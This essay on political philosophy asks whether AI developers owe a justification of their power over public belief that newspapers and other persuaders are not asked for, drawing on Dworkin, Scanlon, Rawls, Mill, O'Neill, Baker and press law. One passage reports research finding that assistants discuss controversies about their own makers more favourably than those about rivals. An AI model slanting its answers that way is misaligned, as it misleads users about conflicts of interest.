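# Why publishers, teachers and advertisers escape demands for legitimacy, and whether AI developers differ

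## What a demand for legitimacy asks

Newspapers, textbook authors, clergy, advertisers and search engines all shape what people believe and value, and people seldom ask who authorised them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now do this too, through how they train their systems to behave, and some philosophers and legal scholars have begun to ask them who authorised it. These scholars are making a legitimacy demand, which means asking those who hold a power to show what gives them the right to hold it, as well as that they use it well. It is not obvious why AI developers should owe an answer when newspapers do not.

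British elections offer a close comparison between newspapers and AI chatbots. Before the general election of 2024, The Sun, Rupert Murdoch's tabloid, endorsed the Labour Party after backing the Conservatives at every general election since 2010, according to BBC News' *The Sun backs Labour saying it's 'time for change'*. The editor needed nobody's permission to switch. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that before Britain's local elections of May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using AI chatbots to decide how to vote, and nearly 5 percent had already done so. These voters were consulting assistants, general-purpose AI systems that people use in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

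When a voter asks an assistant whether to back Labour or the Conservatives, its developer has some control over the answer. The company can train the assistant to name a party, compare the parties, or decline. In September 2026, ChatGPT told a voter in West Virginia that it should not tell him how to vote but could assess candidates by criteria he chose, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Assistants differ a good deal in how often they recommend a party. In January 2026, researchers asked five assistants 61 questions in four languages, each time explicitly requesting a recommendation of a Spanish party. ChatGPT recommended one in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot declined more than 90% of the time, according to Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Can AI decide how I vote?*, which describes the study as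 still in the process of publication.

Unlike an editor, who chooses an endorsement, a developer may never have considered the answer its assistant gives. During Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested assistants with fictional voters whose views matched the parties' positions. ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of tests with a detailed Tisza-aligned profile. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had engineered this, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*. Gaps in the training data or Tisza's rapid rise after 2024 could have contributed.

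### Influence, power and the right to hold it

Influence is any effect one party has on another's beliefs, values or choices. Power is more specific. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) defines it as roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes, including their beliefs and desires. Someone can have this ability without using it, and can affect people without intending to. So a developer that could retrain its assistant to treat Tisza more evenly has power over the Hungarian voters who consult it, whether or not it planned the answers they now get.

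The Sun may have less power than its fame suggests. BBC News notes that since 1979 the paper has only backed the party that won the most seats, but the Columbia Journalism Review finds it unclear whether Murdoch can decide who wins or merely backs the party that already looks likely to win. If he follows the voters, the paper may have some influence on them but little power over who governs.

Lazar defines governing as a kind of power that consists in settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A state governs its citizens in this sense, but an editor does not govern readers. Lazar thinks assistants do govern their users, because developers train them to refuse certain requests, which removes options, and the model itself does much of the interpreting of the rules. His examples are a user who wants instructions for a bomb and one who wants to deceive a third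 party with a false identity. These examples support a claim about what people can do with an assistant. Showing that a developer governs what people believe takes a further argument, since a voter who reads an assistant's account of Labour's housing policy remains free to reject it.

Authority is the right to govern, and people have a duty not to resist those who govern them with authority. "Legitimacy" is more ambiguous. Lazar uses the word mainly for proper procedure, but acknowledges that most political philosophers use it for the right to rule, which he calls authority. The majority's sense suits the comparison with editors better, provided it covers the right to hold any power and not only the power to govern. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) use this wider sense in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, where they ask why some people may hold power over others in a society of free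 and equal individuals. Their subject is software that makes decisions about people, for instance by screening job applicants or scoring defendants before trial. But they count as power any ability to make unilateral decisions that affect others' interests, and a developer's decisions about an assistant can fit that description.

### Three questions about a power

Lazar holds that anyone who wants to justify a power has to answer three questions: whether its ends are justified, whether its procedures are proper, and whether the right party holds it. For an assistant that discusses political parties, the first question is whether its answers are fair and useful to voters. The second is whether anything, such as stable rules or a route for complaints, constrains the developer when it changes those answers. The third is why this company should decide the matter at all, and this is the question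 people are asking when they demand legitimacy.

A good answer to one question does not answer the others. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a brilliant investor who cares about a friend and would manage the friend's money far better than the friend does. None of this entitles the investor to take over the friend's accounts. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, the quasi-judicial body that Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. He grants that the Board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he denies that it has authority, because Facebook set it up unilaterally.

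Lazar insists on the question about the holder because of three values. If A has power over B, B risks wrongful interference, which threatens B's liberty. A also stands above B, which violates equality. And if A has such power over a whole society, its members do not jointly determine the terms on which they live. Good conduct by A reduces the first worry, but A still stands above B. Lazar therefore complains that AI companies which advertise their success at "aligning" models with human values have addressed only the question about ends, since they decide what counts as safe unilaterally and without transparency. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the constitution Anthropic wrote to set out principles for how its Claude models should behave. It argues that the document reflects Anthropic's own values and lacks a connection to any political community.

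Showing that the right person holds a power does not always require a vote, though Lazar thinks that authority to govern must come from the community through democratic procedures. Stone and Mittelstadt are more permissive. They expect consent to suffice for some powers, reasons that all reasonable people could accept for others, and democratic authorisation for others still. In some cases the answer is trivial. A girl may choose her birthday dinner whatever her brother prefers. Lazar also allows for this in a note, which says that where A's power comes from acting within a domain that is properly A's own, A is the right holder and may use whatever procedure A likes. An editor would presumably defend an endorsement in this way, since the page belongs to the paper. Much of the disagreement about AI developers is over whether an assistant's answers belong to the company in the same way.

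### Honesty, accuracy and public approval

Most complaints about persuaders are not about their right to persuade. A newspaper that libels someone may owe compensation. An advertiser that lies about a product has broken a duty of honesty, and the publisher of a chemistry textbook should make sure the experiments in it are safe.

Developers already face demands for accuracy and honesty. On accuracy, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbot services by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy. In data from October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On honesty, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and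 OpenAI tend to discuss controversies about their own makers more favourably than controversies about other companies. The paper suggests that developers might train models to disclose this conflict of interest. A company could fix both problems without explaining why it should decide how millions of voters hear Labour described.

Conversely, good results can justify a particular use of a power that nobody had the right to hold. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose government was illegitimate but was still right to enforce the law against murder.

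A demand for explanation can be a demand for honesty or for legitimacy. A user who wants to know whether an assistant has a conflict of interest is asking for honesty. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that the powerful have a further duty to explain themselves, owed primarily to the political community as a whole, because that community's authorisation gives them the right to their power. On this view, citizens need to know the rules to judge whether the rule-maker should have the job, and even people who never use the system are owed an explanation.

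Legitimacy can also be confused with public approval. Social scientists often follow Max Weber and call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. Abiri (2026) uses this sociological sense in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns "by what right those objectives are set and enforced" and whether the people subject to the system accept that authority as justified. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis.

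Stone and Mittelstadt object to basing legitimacy on public belief, since the public can be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people grow reluctant to re-examine institutions they depend on every day, which gives widely used software some protection from scrutiny. Abiri's sense of legitimacy is the useful one for predicting resistance to AI companies and for designing laws that might prevent it. But the objection seems right when deciding whether developers owe a justification that newspapers do not, because a poll showing that users trust or resent ChatGPT would not settle that question.

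### The parity argument

The simplest reply to a demand for legitimacy is that AI developers do what other persuaders have always done. This parity argument can be reconstructed from the following premises.

1. Newspapers, textbook authors, clergy, advertisers and search engines influence what people believe and value.
2. They need no special authorisation for this, provided they meet ordinary duties such as honesty and disclosure.
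3. AI developers also influence what people believe and value, and nothing about the way they do it makes a moral difference to whether they need authorisation.
4. Parties whose conduct does not differ in any morally relevant way should face the same demands.
5. Therefore AI developers need no more authorisation than newspapers or advertisers do.

Premise 2 draws on theories of free speech and free association that excuse private persuasion, and it has support even among critics of the technology industry. In *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Ted Lechterman separates justice, which concerns "what the rules should be", from legitimacy, which concerns "who makes the rules". He criticizes the ethics of technology for neglecting legitimacy. Yet he holds that firms, religious societies and clubs ordinarily need not run themselves democratically,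 because citizens should be free to form many kinds of private associations if they already control the basic institutions of their society.

The parity argument has a counterpart in law. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that worries about liberal bias in popular chatbots and orders the companies to ensure that their chatbots' political information reflects diverse viewpoints. Many people who would oppose such an order to a newspaper might accept it for a chatbot, and under the parity argument they need to justify the difference.

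One way to resist is to reject premise 2 and hold that the older persuaders should have faced the question too. Lechterman partly takes this view of Google. He argues that even people who never use its search engine live in a society where Google controls the flow of information and substantially influences which ideas prevail. He also makes the exemption for private associations conditional. Where democratic institutions are weak or absent, companies acquire duties not to exploit the gap, to help bring about democratic control, and to observe democratic constraints in their own conduct. On this view, a newspaper's freedom from legitimacy demands depends partly on the strength of the democratic institutions around it. Rejecting premise 2 outright has a serious drawback, however, because requiring editors to obtain authorisation looks much like licensing the press.

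The other way is to reject premise 3 by finding a relevant difference. Stone and Mittelstadt offer a general one, arguing that when automation brings a new party into a relation of power, or changes the power that an existing party wields, a new relation exists and needs legitimation. They are arguing against the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who denies that AI creates such requirements, on the ground that organisations use it within systems that are already coercive or that it does not make coercion more pervasive. Applied to persuasion, though, their test would require legitimation for every new newspaper, because each stands in a new relation to its readers. Stone and Mittelstadt do assume that powers already legitimated, such as a company's legal power to hire and fire, need no further warrant. A newspaper's founder could claim to be using such a power, but so could the founder of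 an AI company. An opponent of parity therefore has to name some property of the developer's influence that matters for reasons other than its novelty.

### A test for each difference

The main candidates for such a distinguishing feature are the scale of AI developers' influence, the difficulty of avoiding it, its delivery through personalised conversation, its opacity, its control from a single point, and the absence of competing voices. Whether each one qualifies depends on three questions.

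1. When an older persuader has the feature, does it give people good reason to make a legitimacy demand?
2. Do AI developers in fact have the feature, and to what degree?
3. Does the feature call for authorisation, or would ordinary regulation, such as a duty to disclose or to correct errors, answer the complaint?

The question about older persuaders helps prevent special pleading. If nobody minds a feature in a newspaper, a critic who objects to it in an assistant should explain why. Existing practice is evidence on this point but doesn't settle it, because people can fail to ask questions they should ask, and someone who rejects premise 2 will say they have failed to do so here. The question about AI developers is empirical, and measurement may show that some of the features are weaker than described. The question about remedies matters because a real difference may justify no more than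 a label or a fine.

Inaccuracy shows how the test works. When newspapers make mistakes, readers ask for corrections or damages, and do not usually conclude that the editor needed a mandate. Assistants make mistakes too, as the figures on voting questions show, but better testing and a duty to correct would fully resolve that complaint. Even serious inaccuracy therefore does not refute the parity argument.

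## Why private persuasion is usually excused

The parity argument assumes that the older persuaders need no special authorisation. Four philosophers give reasons to believe this, though each was mainly concerned with another question. Ronald Dworkin asked what political equality requires, T. M. Scanlon and John Stuart Mill asked what speech a state may suppress, and John Rawls asked what kinds of reasons citizens owe one another when they decide on basic laws. Each of their arguments applies only to persuaders who meet a particular condition.

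A legal right to free speech does not settle whether private persuasion needs justification. Scanlon (2011), in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, describes the constitutional right as a limit on government policies, which leaves open what private parties owe each other. The law lets a man break a promise to visit his mother, but she can still ask him to justify breaking it. Similarly, people who think the state may not silence an editor can still ask what entitles the editor to sway millions of voters. A good excuse for private persuasion has to answer Lazar's worries about liberty, equality and collective self-government.

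### Dworkin on unequal influence

A newspaper owner can affect an election far more than an ordinary reader can. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), where he summarises part of his earlier essay "What Is Equality? Part 4: Political Equality" (1987), Dworkin argues that this need not breach political equality. He distinguishes two kinds of political power. A person's impact is the difference she can make on her own, by voting for or choosing one thing rather than another. Her influence also includes the difference she can make by leading or inducing others to believe, vote or choose as she does.

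Equal votes in equal districts give citizens equal impact, even if one is rich enough to control a newspaper and another is too poor to buy a copy. Anyone who thinks the poorer citizen lacks equal power therefore needs a more demanding ideal, such as equal influence. Under that ideal, every successful editor would have too much power.

To test the ideal of equal political influence, Dworkin asks what is wrong with the influence of a Rockefeller. One answer is that any large inequality of influence is wrong, whatever its source. Another is that nobody should have that much money, and that the influence it buys is especially bad because it helps the rich keep their other advantages. To tell these answers apart, he imagines a society that has distributed wealth fairly. Some people there still have more influence because they spend more of their fair share on campaigns, have studied subjects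 on which others want advice, or lead lives that others admire. If unequal influence were wrong in itself, this society would have to hold them back, but Dworkin thinks it would have no reason to.

Dworkin applies the same test to the complaint that women have too little power. Much of the gap comes from discrimination and stereotypes, which are unjust. But if a society removed them and the average power of men and women still differed, in either direction, he doubts that the difference alone would be a defect.

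Dworkin also thinks the ideal of equal influence would damage politics. Citizens who worried about having too much or too little influence would be treating power as a possession to divide up, when they should care whether the community acts justly. People with moral convictions campaign because they think they are right, and he says the result would be "a pointless minuet of deference" if they limited their own influence.

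Dworkin's argument excuses an editor whose influence comes from readers who find the newspaper convincing. It offers less of an excuse to an editor whose influence comes from an unjust fortune, because Dworkin assumed that wealth was fairly distributed. But the complaint there is about the fortune, and a tax would address it more directly than requiring a licence to publish.

The argument also assumes that people gain influence by acceptable means. Dworkin holds that a democratic community may try to change its members' minds by persuasion, which he understands as using means that enhance rather than corrupt their cognitive ability, but may not shape their convictions by coercive, hidden or indirect means. He does not extend this limit to private persuaders, but his defence of unequal influence seems to need a similar limit. An adviser whom people trust for her knowledge deserves her influence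 in a way that someone who tricks them does not. So the excuse depends on people being moved by reasons they can assess.

Li (2022) could support the objection that Dworkin treats political equality too lightly. Li argues that people's equal moral standing gives them a right to equal votes, and that theories of fair distribution cannot consistently endorse equal votes while applying moral equality only to the distribution of resources. Even if Li is right, this conclusion is about votes, which are a matter of impact, while the excuse for editors depends only on the claim about influence.

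### What makes a reason assessable

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses a definition by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas that helps make the condition more exact. On this definition, A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if A brings this about only by giving B reasons, B adopts the attitude because of those reasons, and A intends all of this. Requiring A to state the reasons outright would exclude too much. A video showing the horrors of factory farming with little narration gives viewers reasons to think the practice wrong, and someone who changes her mind after watching it may be responding rationally. Advertisers and novelists can therefore meet the condition without setting out premises and a conclusion.

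A neutral tone doesn't guarantee that an audience can assess what it hears. McKenna gives the example of a historian who claims to set out the facts but selects the ones that flatter a favoured figure. The historian is manipulating readers even if each reason they get is true. They could notice the omissions if they knew the historian's loyalties or had read a rival account, so whether they can assess the book depends partly on what else they have access to.

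### Scanlon on the hearer's own judgment

Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972) starts from the puzzle that strong doctrines of free expression protect some acts even when they lead to harms that would normally justify punishment. Suppose a pamphlet convinces a reader that landlords deserve to have their windows broken, and he breaks one. It isn't obvious why the law should punish him but not the pamphleteer, whose words helped cause the damage.

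Scanlon answers with the Millian Principle, which says that two kinds of harm cannot count in favour of a legal restriction on speech. One is the harm of coming to hold false beliefs because of what someone said. The other is the harm people do through acts that a speaker led them to think worth doing. He argues that autonomous people regard themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action, so they could not give a state the authority to protect them from false beliefs by silencing speakers. Someone who is persuaded by a pamphlet to break a window has judged its reasons good enough, so the damage does not count in favour of banning the pamphlet. The principle does not protect an inventor who publishes an easy recipe for nerve gas, since the recipe supplies a means of killing people rather than a reason to do it.

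When The Sun backs Labour and a reader votes accordingly, the editor has offered a view, but the reader has freely decided how to vote. This holds only if the reader can weigh what the paper says. Scanlon allows for exceptions when people's ability to deliberate is badly impaired, which is one way to explain why a state may punish someone who falsely shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre. The audience has no time to consider whether the speaker is reliable. So a message that most adults could assess might still not be excused if it reaches people who are panicking or very young.

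Scanlon later lost confidence in this argument. He came to think autonomy was too vague to determine which restrictions are wrong, and preferred to ask how restrictions affect people's interests as speakers and audiences. Godfrey-Smith (2026), who draws on the 1972 essay to support broad tolerance of expression, acknowledges that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. This change makes the excuse less absolute. If hearers have an interest in being able to judge, rather than a sovereignty that rules out interference, then a persuader who makes judgment harder loses some protection, even if hearers could still resist with effort.

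### Rawls on associations that people can leave

Some persuaders don't offer reasons that everyone can assess. A bishop may settle a question by citing revelation, and church members are supposed to accept the answer because of its source. Dworkin and Scanlon offer little in the bishop's defence, but Rawls does offer a defence.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguishes the public reason that citizens should use when they argue about constitutional essentials from the nonpublic reasons of associations such as churches, universities and scientific societies. These associations can have authority over their members, as when a church defines heresy or a university sets the standard for a pass. They don't have to defend such decisions in terms that all citizens could accept, because their members freely accept their authority. A liberal state does not punish apostasy, so a believer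 who stops recognising the church's authority is free to leave.

Rawls contrasts this with the state, which most people enter by birth. They can usually emigrate, but he denies that this makes their acceptance of its authority free, because leaving means giving up the society and culture that formed them. Most church members also grew up in their faith, but Rawls thinks that they accept it freely, politically speaking, as long as they have liberty of conscience.

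The excuse therefore depends on exit, the ability to leave a source of influence for another, or for none, without unbearable hardship. Rawls emphasises the legal right to leave, but his treatment of emigration suggests that this right is not enough. If leaving a country is so hard that a legal right to emigrate doesn't make the state's authority voluntary, then a legal right to leave a church may not make the church's authority voluntary for a woman whose family and employer would cut her off.

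A person can escape The Sun's influence on her own beliefs by no longer reading it, but she still lives under the government its readers help to elect. If she complains about the paper's influence on other people's votes, the editor can't answer by pointing to easy exit and needs Dworkin's argument or Mill's instead.

### Mill on rivals who can reply

C. L. Ten points out on The Victorian Web that Mill's defence of open discussion in *On Liberty* (1859), often treated as an argument about finding the truth, also makes a claim about what it takes to hold a belief rationally. Mill argues that people who suppress an opinion because they are sure it is false implicitly claim to be infallible. Since people are fallible, they can have rational grounds for thinking an opinion true only if others are free to dispute it. Ten distinguishes this from Mill's argument that false opinions are useful even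 to people who already believe the truth. Without discussion, they hold it as a "dead dogma", and neither appreciate its full meaning nor let it properly influence them.

Both arguments make a persuader's opponents essential. A Conservative who reads only Conservative newspapers may be right about taxes, but on Mill's view he has poor grounds for confidence until he has heard the other side from people who believe it and defend it in earnest, rather than in summary from his own teachers. The excuse for any single newspaper is therefore that others can answer it before the same audience, which is called counterspeech. A legal right to reply in a pamphlet that none of the paper's readers will see does not provide this. Mill likewise thought formal freedom was not enough, because social pressure could silence opinions as effectively as law.

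Riley (2005) argues in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression* that Mill does not treat expression as a purely private matter. Speech affects other people, so society may in principle regulate it, as it may regulate trade. Mill favours leaving both largely alone because this policy generally works best, but he allows exceptions when speech does severe damage. In his own example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may not shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. If Riley is right, supporting free discussion because opponents correct each other gives no reason to be content when only one of them can reach the audience, just as supporting free trade because competition benefits buyers gives no reason to defend a monopoly.

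### O'Neill on institutions that borrow an individual's freedom

The argument so far treats a person with an opinion and a company with a printing press alike. The philosopher Onora O'Neill denies that this is legitimate. She re-examined press freedom in the BBC's annual Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust* (O'Neill 2002), and sets out the objection in a short paper, *Conceptions of Press Freedom in a Globalising World* (O'Neill 2008).

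O'Neill accepts that individuals should be free to express themselves, even inaccurately and obscurely, with exceptions for serious defamation and hate speech. Declarations of human rights protect this freedom because individuals are vulnerable. But we don't normally extend it to powerful institutions. Governments, companies and universities have to be accountable for what they communicate, and academics submit to peer review. She sees no reason why the conglomerates of Rupert Murdoch or Silvio Berlusconi should have a freedom designed for people who needed protection from power.

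She also doubts that unrestricted speech is a good way to find the truth, and borrows an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Courts, universities and research institutes exist to find things out, and they regulate speech closely. Spectators may not interrupt witnesses at a trial, and nobody thinks that letting them do so would help the court find the truth. This is a problem for Mill's view, because it suggests that rivals are more useful when they follow rules about evidence.

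O'Neill thinks a better argument for press freedom is that citizens in a democracy need information. But this argument supports a free press only so far as the press informs citizens accurately and in ways they can assess. To judge a report, readers need context, evidence and qualifications, and they need to know who is speaking. O'Neill suggests that owners, editors and reporters could disclose their financial interests, as people in public life often have to. A reader who learns that a columnist owns shares in a company can then discount her praise of it.

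The best reply is that an institution can rely on the freedom of its audience, so it doesn't need to claim an individual's freedom of expression. Scanlon's argument protects people who want to decide for themselves what to believe, and they have the same interest in hearing a case whether it comes from a lone pamphleteer or a large company. A publisher can also point to the freedom of the people who formed it. Mill's basic liberties include the freedom of adults to unite for any harmless purpose, provided nobody forces or deceives them, and individuals often have to pool their money to be heard at all.

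I find this reply convincing against the claim that size alone removes the excuse, but it gives O'Neill much of what she wants.

If a publisher's freedom rests on the audience's ability to judge, it lasts only as long as the publisher leaves that ability intact. She also proposes modest remedies. She would prefer stronger self-regulation but, if that fails, would accept statutory rules about how the media work, though not about what they publish. These are duties of accuracy and disclosure, and an editor could fulfil all of them without showing a mandate to persuade.

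### Baker on spreading the power to persuade

The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker objects to how societies distribute the means of persuasion. His *Media Concentration* (2002) counts an undemocratic distribution of power among the problems with concentrated ownership. According to a review of his later book, *Media Concentration and Democracy*, he is concerned with "communicative power", the power to shape public opinion by conveying preferences, views and visions. Baker thinks democracy requires a wide distribution of this power, and that for the media this plausibly means "a maximum dispersal of media ownership".

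Baker concedes that this argument rests on normative appeal rather than empirical evidence, which also makes it hard to refute with evidence. If a study found that large media companies publish excellent journalism, he could accept the finding and still object to their power, although he allows that the objection may not always be conclusive. His two other arguments depend more on the facts. He argues that dispersed ownership guards against abuses of media power and probably produces more owners who care about journalism as well as profit.

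LPE Project's *Towards a Media Democracy Agenda* credits Baker with showing how a society's policy choices about its media allocate individual and collective power. If laws on ownership and licensing help determine who can reach the public, a newspaper's owner cannot justify that reach just by saying that the paper is private property.

Dworkin's imagined society offers the best reply to the demand for a wide distribution of communicative power. Everyone there can afford to publish, and most people choose to read the same gifted writer. She has far more communicative power than anyone else, and taking it away would override her readers' choices. Baker could answer that he wants to disperse ownership, not audiences. But then his proposal permits large inequalities of influence, which somewhat weakens his first argument.

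This reply doesn't answer the argument about abuse, which doesn't depend on the idea that influence should be equal. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a popular newspaper can still fear what would happen if one owner controlled most newspapers and decided to misreport an election. Limits on how much one company may own would reduce that danger, again without requiring editors to get permission to publish.

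### The conditions

Together, the excuses and the objections yield five conditions.

1. Assessable reasons: the persuader moves people by reasons that this particular audience is able to weigh. Dworkin and Scanlon both need this.
2. Exit: people can leave the source for another, or for none, at a bearable cost. Rawls's excuse for churches and universities depends on it.
3. Rivals: others can answer the persuader before the same audience, as Mill's argument requires.
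4. Known source: people can tell who is trying to persuade them and what interests that party has. This comes from O'Neill, and it often determines whether people can assess the reasons they hear.
5. Dispersed control: no single party controls most of the sources that people rely on. This is Baker's condition.

Newspapers can have rivals without control over them being dispersed, and the reverse is also possible. Ten newspapers that argue with each other may all belong to one company, which could end the argument at any time. A country may also have hundreds of independent owners, each with the only newspaper in its town, so that readers have no local rival.

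Each excuse stops applying only when its own condition fails. A church that asks for faith may not give reasons its members can assess, but Rawls's argument still excuses its authority over members who can leave. A town's only newspaper has no local rival, so Mill's argument doesn't excuse it, but Scanlon's still does if readers can judge its reports. A critic who demands legitimacy from a persuader therefore has to identify the excuse the persuader relies on and show that its condition fails. Even then, it may be enough to restore the condition, for example by telling readers who owns a newspaper if they don't know.

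## Newspapers and broadcasters

People have asked newspaper owners by what right they hold their power. The best-known British example is from March 1931, when Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, led the Conservative Party in opposition. Lord Beaverbrook, who owned the Daily Express, and Lord Rothermere, who owned the Daily Mail, wanted him out. Monck's *Tony Blair and press dictatorship* puts the two papers' combined readership at about 6 million. The two owners backed a rival to the official Conservative candidate in a London by-election, on a platform of free trade within the British Empire.

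In a speech shortly before the vote, Baldwin called the papers "engines of propaganda" for the changing wishes of two men, as The Spectator reported in *Mr. Baldwin's Speech* (1931). He said the owners wanted "power without responsibility", which he called the prerogative of the harlot throughout the ages. The Kipling Society credits the phrase about power to Baldwin's cousin, Rudyard Kipling.

One of Baldwin's complaints was about dishonesty. The Daily Mail had written that a leader who had lost his own fortune could hardly restore the country's. Baldwin replied that only a cad could have written this, and that lawyers had told him he could sue for libel, according to the Press Association's *Baldwin Hits Out*. His other complaint was a demand for legitimacy, and it would have stood even if the papers had printed nothing false. Two unelected men were trying to choose the leader of a major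 party, and they would not have to answer for it if they chose badly.

Rothermere replied that Winston Churchill or Neville Chamberlain would lead the party better, and that he and Beaverbrook wanted to bring it back to real Conservatism. This defends his aims but not his right to pursue them through a newspaper. He could have said that the owners had put their case to the voters, who were free to reject it and did so by electing the official candidate. Dworkin's argument about unequal influence would support this answer. But that argument applies only if persuaders give people reasons they can assess, so the owners could not rely on it if Baldwin was right about the half-truths and misquotations.

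### The Hutchins Commission

In the United States, the Commission on Freedom of the Press, usually called the Hutchins Commission, examined the question at greater length in *A Free and Responsible Press* (1947). Henry Luce, whose company published Time magazine, proposed the inquiry in 1942, and the company paid most of the cost. Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, chose the members. The report covered radio, films, magazines and books as well as newspapers.

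The commission argued that the traditional case for press freedom depended on conditions that no longer held. When Americans adopted the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of the press, a printer could become a publisher by borrowing a few dollars, and anyone whose views the existing papers ignored could start another. By the 1940s, publishing was big business. Only one in twelve cities with a daily newspaper had competing dailies, and in 100 places the owner of the only newspaper also owned the only radio station, according to the condensed version of the report in Nieman Reports' *1947: Freedom for What?* (1947). Keeping the government out still protected the few who owned a press, but it no longer gave everyone else a chance to be heard.

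The commission concluded that owners had a moral right to publish only if they accepted duties to the public. It said society needed the press to provide a truthful account of events in context, a forum for criticism, a representative picture of society's different groups, a clear presentation of its goals and values, and news that reached everyone. It also said large media companies should think of themselves as common carriers of public discussion, like railways that must accept all customers, and publish important ideas they disagreed with. The commission did not propose to make this a legal duty.

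The commission kept the moral right separate from the legal one because it distrusted the state as an enforcer. A deliberate liar forfeits the moral right to publish, but courts that tried to judge writers' motives would endanger honest critics too. Breaking up a media company was also riskier than breaking up an oil monopoly, because the government department that brought the case could use it to apply political pressure. The commission therefore relied mainly on the public and on the press's own standards. It proposed an independent agency, funded by gifts, to report on the press each year. However, its evidence on self-regulation was discouraging. The American Society of Newspaper Editors had adopted a code of ethics but soon afterwards dropped a case of gross malpractice by one of its members.

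These requirements cover how owners should use their power but do little to justify their having it. An owner who met every requirement would still decide, without anyone's authorisation, which ideas reached the public. The commission tolerated this because it thought government control would be worse. But it warned that if the press stayed irresponsible, the public would eventually demand such control and amend the First Amendment to get it.

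Many newspapers replied that they already answered to their customers. This defence is reasonable where dissatisfied readers can buy another paper, but the commission's figures suggested that in most cities they could not. The Chicago Tribune, which was more hostile, wrote that the commission had no more public authority than any 13 customers of a local saloon, according to reactions collected in Nieman Reports' *Commemorative Double Issue* (1947). The Tribune was applying the demand for legitimacy to its critics, although it had no public authority by that standard either.

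The columnist Walter Lippmann thought the Hutchins Commission was naive to recommend that newspapers criticise each other, since public criticism from colleagues is too hard to take. Yet within days the Chicago Sun had published an editorial attacking the Tribune's coverage of the report as biased. Chicago still had competing papers, which most American cities lacked. Blanchard (1977), in *The Hutchins Commission*, found that people were still repeating the commission's ideas thirty years later, despite the hostile reception.

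### Why American law treats radio and newspapers differently

The Hutchins Commission wanted the press to carry opposing views voluntarily. American courts later considered whether the law could require it to do so, and they gave different answers for radio and newspapers.

In November 1964, a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast a programme in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book criticising the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials. Cook asked for free airtime to reply, and the station refused. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, ruled that the station had to give it to him. Under its fairness doctrine, broadcasters had to cover public issues, represent opposing views fairly, and let people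 answer personal attacks.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this ruling in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so if 100 people want to broadcast on 10 frequencies, the government has to refuse most of them. Those who get a licence have no better claim to speak than those who don't, so the government may treat the licence holder as a proxy for the whole community and require it to share its frequency with people who disagree. The Court held that the rights of listeners come before those of broadcasters. It also quoted Mill's view that people should hear opinions from those who actually believe them.

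Broadcasters objected that stations would avoid controversy if covering it meant giving away airtime. The Court called this speculative and said the FCC could insist that stations cover important issues. Broadcasters also argued that frequencies were no longer scarce. The Court disagreed, and added that even where frequencies were unused, established stations had an advantage over newcomers because the government had chosen them first. The duty is therefore partly something stations owe in return for being chosen. The Court left open whether the same duty would be justified if frequencies were plentiful but the FCC licensed only as many stations as the market could support.

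In 1972 the Miami Herald published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his reply. A Florida law entitled candidates to free and equally prominent space to answer such attacks. In the case that followed, supporters of the law argued, much as the Hutchins Commission had, that a few owners now controlled what the public heard.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down Florida's right-of-reply law in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). It described the argument about concentrated media ownership at length but denied that it could justify the law. The Court held that the Constitution does not require the press to be responsible, and that forcing a paper to print a reply penalises it for what it has published, because the reply takes up space and costs money. Editors might then avoid controversy. Even if a reply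 cost nothing, the law would still intrude on the editor's job of deciding what to print.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile. The Court treated the danger that a right of reply would make editors timid as speculative in 1969 but inescapable in 1974. Starting a rival daily newspaper in Miami may well have been harder than starting a radio station, so if the aim is to let the public hear both sides, the Miami Herald's readers needed help at least as much as the radio station's listeners. The difference is that the station had a government licence to use something the government had denied to others, and the Herald did not.

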